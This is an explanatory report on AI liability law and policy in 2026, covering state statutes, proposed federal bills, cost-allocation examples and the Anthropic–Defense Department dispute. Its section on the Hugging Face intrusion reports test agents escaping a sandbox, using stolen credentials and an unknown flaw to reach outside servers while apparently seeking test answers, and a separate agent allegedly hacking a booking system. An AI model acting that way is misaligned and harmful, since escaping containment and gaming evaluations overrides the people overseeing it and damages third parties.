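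### California's AB 316 and Colorado's new law

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In 2024, Air Canada suggested something similar to a Canadian tribunal, that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares.

AB 316 doesn't itself make anybody liable, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or another basis for the claim. Defendants can argue that their system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. In the hiring case, the software firm couldn't argue in its defense that the agent decided by itself, but it could blame the recruiter for not reading the applications. The developer could blame the firm's training data. Srinivasan notes that AB 316 doesn't say how to divide responsibility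 when several companies' agents interact.

The law therefore probably changes less than its wording suggests. It mainly stops a defendant from using an agent's independence as an excuse. A company that gives an agent broad permissions can still argue that what the agent did was unforeseeable, and courts will find it difficult to separate that argument from the excuse that the agent acted autonomously.

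Colorado has moved from a general duty of care towards requiring documentation and notices. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. The legislature postponed that law, then replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

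The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Developers must give deployers documentation about a tool's intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use automated tools that materially influence important decisions, explain unfavourable outcomes, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. The state's attorney general enforces these duties.

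A rejected applicant in Colorado would therefore learn that software had ranked them and could ask a person to review the decision, which may help them more than a lawsuit would. But companies would no longer have a specific state duty to look for discrimination before anyone complained. Individual complaints are also a poor way to discover a pattern such as a penalty for career gaps, because each applicant sees only one decision.

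*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet. They escaped, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

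Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR, which investigated the incident, thought they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. The agents accessed five customer datasets. No customer had repurposed a model, and no product was involved. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* misleadingly says that OpenAI "released" the model.

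California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges unfair and deceptive business practices and asks the court to end a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the public shares. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that the company answered subpoenas partly with "self-serving blog posts".

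OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and said it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not ruled on any of these allegations.

The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost

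80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. If it instead counted every Californian who had seen a misleading safety claim, a million people would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant. The orders may matter more than the money, since they could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

The nuisance claim is uncertain. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by school districts against social media companies, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. That decision doesn't settle California's case, because the districts sued over their own losses, while an attorney general sues on the public's behalf.

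The intrusion shows what capable agents can do with the right tools when containment fails, but not how often a customer's agent running a released model would do the same, because customers use different instructions, permissions and safeguards. A court ruling on OpenAI's testing would also give little guidance on component parts or alterations, since OpenAI controlled the models, the software around them and the task.

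The incident could still affect later cases by making similar break-ins foreseeable. If a customer's agent breaks into a website in 2027, the agent's developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it. If Hugging Face sued for damages in California, AB 316 would also prevent OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense.

### Lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. The argument for this view is that companies know their own systems best, and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to find problems that no regulator has thought of. Courts can also adapt old rules to new uses without waiting for Congress.

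This approach works only if existing law makes somebody liable. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to find when an agent does something nobody asked for. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If neither the user nor the developer intended this, the statute may not apply to either. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and nobody would be liable. He develops this criticism in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026). In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) considers the gaps especially important for model developers.

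Lawsuits also come after the harm and take years. The Workday case began in 2023 and still hasn't reached a decision on whether the software discriminated. The threat of damages is also a much weaker deterrent against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company responsible, because victims can't collect more than the company has.

Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a bill from Senator Mark Warner on consumer AI agents.

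| Proposal | What it would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill | Make developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills | Courts would still have to decide what is reasonable, and other harms fall outside it |
| Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act | Require limited, revocable user permission for consumer agents, and records of what they do | It would help to prove a claim but wouldn't settle who pays |
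| Representative Trahan's draft bill in the House | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Developers could pay for uses that they can't see or stop |

Trahan's approach would help claimants most, because they wouldn't have to prove what a careful AI company does while the standards are still forming. It would also be hardest on open-weight developers, who can't withdraw a model after somebody alters it. The Hawley–Murphy bill would be easier on them, but a developer might satisfy it with limits that a modifier could remove with little effort, unless courts considered the risk of removal when deciding what was reasonable.

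The Regulatory Review summarises an article in which Maarten Herbosch argues that tort law needs only targeted changes, not an overhaul. He would treat substandard training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is strictly liable. In the hiring case, that could help hold the software firm responsible for its biased records, though an applicant would still need a claim that covers a lost chance at a job.

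The administration's position also depends on the states, because the liability law it relies on is mostly state law. Congressional Republicans proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, and Goldman noted that its effect on suits like *Garcia* would depend on the final wording. A broad version could block the lawsuits that the White House now wants to rely on. None of the liability bills had become law by early December 2026.

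## How should responsibility be divided among developer, modifier, deployer and user?

Anyone drafting a liability bill has to decide which company should pay for a harm, and why. Judges and scholars have suggested several grounds: control over the system, ability to foresee the harm, cost of preventing it, knowledge of the actual use, and ability to pay. When one company makes and runs a product, these grounds usually all point to that company, but after a change of use they often point to different companies. On balance, the arguments favour letting injured third parties claim from both the developer and the deployer, though this works much better for hosted models than for downloaded ones.

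### Five principles that can conflict

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that accountability should fall on whoever is actually responsible for each part of a system's production and use. They point to EU data protection law, where the Court of Justice looks at who really influences the handling of personal data, even if a contract names somebody else. A company doesn't usually answer for parts of the supply chain it doesn't influence.

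Foreseeability is the traditional test in negligence. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *AI Agents & Liability*, propose using technical research on AI systems' autonomy, complexity and adaptability to work out which harms developers should foresee and what they could reasonably do about them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident costs should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that the better a deployer understands an agent and its limits, the more care the law should expect from the deployer.

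The argument from ability to pay goes back at least to *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), in which the California judge Roger Traynor reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers, while a single injury can ruin the victim. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the problem of many hands has led some scholars to call for strict liability for AI systems, or for holding the whole enterprise liable.

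The haulage company's recruiting agent shows how these principles come apart.

| Principle | Who would mainly answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The haulage company for how recruiters work, the software firm for the biased scores | No company controls the whole chain |
| Foreseeability | The software firm, since busy recruiters predictably stop reading | Almost any use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable |
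| Cheapest prevention | The software firm, which could remove the bias once for all its customers | It requires cost figures that may not exist |
| Knowledge of the use | The haulage company, which could see what its recruiter did | It can reward a company for not looking |
| Ability to pay | Probably the developer | The developer may have had no way to prevent the harm |

The recruiter made the decisive change, but employers are generally responsible for mistakes that staff make at work. Private users vary widely in how much control they have over the harm. Someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with a fraud has more control than any company and should answer first. A teenager in distress has very little, and shouldn't lose a claim because of a rule in the terms of service.

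Cobbe and colleagues trace much of the conflict to the "accountability horizon". A company can usually see whom it deals with directly, and perhaps one step beyond. As a result, often nobody knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risk. They criticised the draft AI Act for moving a developer's duties to any customer that changed a system's purpose, because such a customer couldn't meet the requirements about training and testing and might be tempted to pretend that it had. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to help, unless the provider has opted out.

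*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives further reasons why the people who use a system may not learn of its risks. Suppliers may keep the risks confidential or not realise they have created them, and some risks may arise only when one supplier's technology is combined with another's. It recommends dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These factors are sensible, but a judge would still need to know what to do when they conflict.

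*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about how organisations in real AI supply chains depend on one another. Claims about who typically holds control rest more on reasoning and examples than on data.

Srinivasan lists three possible rules for harm caused by several companies' agents working together: joint liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The choice matters most when one of the companies can't pay. Suppose three developers are 60%, 30% and 10% at fault for a loss of 1,000,000, and the first is bankrupt. Under proportional liability, the victim collects 400,000. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full million from either of the other two, even the one that was 10% at fault. The presumption is simpler to apply, but it could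 be unfair to a developer whose agent chose a reputable partner that then failed.

### What prevention costs at different scales

This example shows why the same company isn't always the one that can prevent a loss most cheaply. A deployment has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 1,000,000. The deployer can cut the chance to 1% by spending 5,000, for instance on training staff to check the output. The developer can cut it to 2% by spending 20,000 on the model. If both act, the chance falls to 0.5%. The total cost is the spending on precautions plus the expected loss.

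| Who takes precautions | Expected loss | Total cost, one deployment | Total cost per deployment, 100 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Developer only | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,200 |
| Deployer only | 10,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Both | 5,000 | 30,000 | 10,200 |

With one deployment, only the deployer should act. If the developer acted too, it would spend 20,000 to reduce the expected loss by another 5,000. But the developer changes the model once for everybody, so with 100 deployments its work costs 200 each. With n deployments, the cost per deployment when both act is

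5,000 + 20,000 ÷ n + 5,000,

which is below 15,000 as soon as n is greater than 4.

For a changed use, n is the number of deployments that share the new risk, which can be far smaller than the developer's total number of customers. If three customers out of a hundred use a chat model to rank job applicants, and the developer's precaution helps only with ranking, those three should take precautions themselves. Once a fifth of customers use the model for ranking, the developer should act as well. This is an argument for increasing the developer's duties as a use spreads, which requires someone to track how many customers have adopted it.

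Liability rules affect whether developers and deployers take precautions. Suppose there are 100 deployments and only the deployers are liable. Each deployer would spend its 5,000 on precautions, but the developer would have no reason to spend 20,000 on its own, even though this would save the deployers 500,000 in total. The deployers could each offer the developer 200 to cover that cost, but Herbosch doubts that such bargaining works well for AI, because developers often can't tell customers exactly how an agent will behave. If only the developer were liable, the deployers would not spend their 5,000, and the cost per deployment would rise to 20,200.

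Both companies have a reason to take precautions if the deployer pays for the harm when it was careless and the developer pays otherwise. A deployer then spends 5,000 on precautions to avoid an expected liability of 20,000. The developer spends 20,000 to reduce its expected liability over 100 deployments from 1,000,000 to 500,000. Fixed shares can work less well. If deployers always paid a quarter of the loss, the precaution would save each of them only 3,750, less than the 5,000 it costs, so they would skip it.

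Real companies rarely know these probabilities, and these calculations express a death or a lost job as an amount of money. The effect of scale is more reliable than the figures.

### Strict liability or negligence for developers

Herbosch would let people who didn't choose to deal with an AI system claim compensation from both its developer and its deployer. He favours strict liability for the developer, especially for complex products such as self-driving cars, while a court would judge the deployer by the care it took. If the deployer is harmed, its own carelessness would reduce what it could recover from the developer.

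His example is a cyclist hit by a partly self-driving car. The cyclist doesn't know that software is steering and can do nothing about it, so making the cyclist bear the loss doesn't prevent any accidents. Under negligence, victims still bear the harm that remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. In the worked example that harm is 5,000 per deployment, and a careful developer has no reason to consider it when deciding whether to sell another hundred, unless strict liability makes the developer pay for it.

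The main objection is that developers can't charge for all the good their products do. Suppose software for reading medical scans brings 5 million in benefits and causes 2 million in harm each year, but the developer earns only 1.5 million. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose half a million a year and withdraw the product, leaving society 3 million a year worse off. Herbosch accepts this objection and suggests that compulsory insurance or public subsidies could cover part of the harm. That seems better than reducing what victims receive, though an official would have to estimate the benefits, and developers would have an incentive to exaggerate them.

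Another objection to strict liability is that a developer may have to pay for a modifier's mistake, which it doesn't control. A defence based on the modifier's carelessness would protect the developer in some cases, but not when the modifier fine-tuned the model carefully and still damaged it. In that case it may be fairer for the modifier to pay, since it chose to make the change and earns money from the result.

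### When knowledge increases liability

Negligence depends partly on what a company knew, so a developer that monitors its customers can increase its own liability. Suppose a new use of a hosted model causes 100,000 of harm a year, and the developer could prevent it for 30,000 if it knew. If the developer has no records of the use, its carelessness is hard to prove, and suppose victims then recover only a fifth of their losses. A developer that doesn't monitor expects to pay 20,000, while one that does must spend 30,000 on prevention or face far stronger claims. The developer therefore saves 10,000 by not monitoring, even though prevention would have left society 70,000 better off.

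If victims could recover in full regardless of what the developer knew, ignorance would cost the developer 100,000 and monitoring would pay for itself. This is one of the best arguments for strict liability for changed uses, which a developer may discover only by looking. Strict liability would still leave the developer some reason not to monitor, because victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer's records might help them.

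Courts that apply negligence can consider what a developer should have known as well as what it knew. This gives the developer less reason to avoid learning how its model is used, but it cannot be sure how much monitoring a judge will expect.

Legislators could require developers to count sensitive uses, or they could limit how claimants use records of those uses. American federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. A claimant can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A rule for monitoring records should protect only companies that acted on what they found, because it would otherwise protect a developer that saw the harm growing and did nothing.

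Herbosch's proposal could give deployers a similar reason to avoid knowledge, since their duty of care grows with their understanding. He reduces this problem by judging deployers on the information the developer supplied, so they could not excuse themselves by saying they hadn't read the manual.

### Open weights

A company that hosts a model can raise its price to cover expected liability, but a company that gives the weights away can't. If it were strictly liable for any harm caused by what others built on its model, it would probably publish only weak models or none. Small firms, researchers and hospitals would then depend more on a few hosted services. This prediction is based on incentives, and there is little experience with such a rule to test it against.

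A complete exemption would let a developer escape liability for a risky model by publishing the weights instead of hosting it. That would reward the developer for giving up control it could have used to prevent harm.

A reasonable middle course is to judge publishers by the care they take before release, while they still control the model. A careful publisher would test what the model can do after somebody has cheaply removed its refusals, leave dangerous material out of the training data, and document known weaknesses. Anyone who builds and sells a product based on the weights would be strictly liable for it. This leaves a gap when an anonymous modifier with no money causes the harm. The victim would then recover nothing unless the publisher had been careless, and would have to rely on a compensation fund or their own insurance.

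### The comparison with off-label prescribing

Medicine has long experience with changed uses. In the United States, a doctor may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for a condition it wasn't approved to treat (off-label prescribing). The drug's maker generally may not promote that use. Under the learned-intermediary rule, which most states follow, the maker must warn the doctor about the drug's risks but usually not each patient, and the doctor answers for a careless prescription.

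Developers could argue for the same division because they test a model for some purposes, while the customer chooses another and knows the particular case. The argument is reasonable for one of Herbosch's examples, in which a doctor uses an AI agent to analyse a patient's scans. The doctor owes the patient a duty of care, could lose their licence, and can ignore the agent's answer.

Most changed uses of AI models have no intermediary comparable to a prescribing doctor. A recruiter needs no licence to rank applicants with a chatbot and owes them no professional duty of care. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is both the prescriber and the patient. A trading program that acts on a model's replies has no human intermediary. Drugs are also easier to learn about, because a tablet's active ingredient stays the same while a hosted model may change within months.

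Even a licensed intermediary is a safeguard only when they exercise judgement. American courts have declined to apply the learned-intermediary rule in some mass vaccination cases, where no doctor weighed the risks for each patient. A radiologist who approves an agent's reports without looking at the scans likewise exercises little judgement about each patient. A developer that knows its customers work this way shouldn't be able to rely on the radiologist as its safeguard.

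The ban on promotion may be the most useful part of the comparison. It lets professionals experiment while preventing makers from profiting by advertising uses they haven't tested. A similar rule for AI would let a developer say nothing about hiring but hold it responsible for hiring uses its advertisements encouraged. It wouldn't protect people from a dangerous use that spreads without advertising.

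### Usage policies, licences, indemnities and insurance

Companies often settle these questions by contract before any court does. A usage policy is a contract term that lists what customers may not do with a model. The developer of a hosted model can enforce the policy by refusing requests, closing accounts or ending the contract, but only after noticing a breach. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues found that AI services made few, if any, checks on who their customers were or what they intended, and suggested "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. They noted that these checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain.

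Such contracts tend to favour the developer, because a customer usually depends on the developer more than the developer depends on any one customer. Developers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. Cobbe and colleagues compare this with 1990s software licences, in which, as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed, sellers claimed firm ownership of their programs while denying liability for defects. A developer that keeps so much control is in a weak position to argue that responsibility should follow control and therefore rest with the customer.

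Licences play a similar role for downloaded models. A developer that discovers a breach can end the licence and sue. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, which gives the owner stronger remedies than a breach of contract. However, whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled, because a training process sets them rather than a person. Enforcement also depends on finding the breach, and restrictions often disappear as people pass models on. A licence is unlikely to deter a fraudster, though it can deter a company with a legal department.

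An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Several large developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, usually on conditions such as keeping the filters on. Customers also commonly agree to cover claims against the developer that arise from the customers' own products. An indemnity is worth only what the company that gave it can pay. If an injured person wins 1,000,000 from a developer, and the software firm that promised to cover the loss has only 200,000, the developer bears the remaining 800,000.

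Insurers enforce an exclusion by refusing to pay. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A deployer might discover only after an accident that its policy doesn't cover the harm. Changing how a model is used adds to this risk, because the policy may cover only the business the company described when it bought the insurance. If the haulage company had told its insurer that a person read every application, the insurer could dispute the claim.

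None of these arrangements can remove a stranger's right to compensation, because the stranger never agreed to them. A developer's terms may still matter as evidence that it gave a warning. Indemnities and insurance can also affect whether the injured person gets paid, since a court judgment is worth little against a company with no assets or insurance. Many countries address this problem for cars by requiring insurance and limiting the exclusions insurers can use against victims. Compulsory insurance could work for AI products in a few high-risk areas, but insurers would need loss records to set premiums, and there are no such records for a new use.

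### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and one of its largest potential customers, the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), went to court over a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of national security models, since March 2025. Anthropic's policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analyzing foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

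In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law didn't yet account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits were based on the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

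Anthropic based its position on its knowledge of the model, while the department cited its authority over how the model was used and its responsibility to the public. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The counterargument is that a customer can always choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one.

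The policy could hardly work as a veto. The court described it as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic couldn't enforce by technical means. Claude Gov's software recorded risk scores for prompts but couldn't intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic also couldn't see directly what the department did with the model, so it had to rely on the department's word. Software did enforce Anthropic's policy for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The ordinary commercial model had more safeguards, and in 2025 it refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement.

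After Anthropic refused the new terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one of these laws and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

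On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

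Both rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier. They don't settle who would have to pay compensation if a model used outside its developer's limits killed the wrong person, and a bystander's claim wouldn't depend on who won the dispute over contract terms. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.
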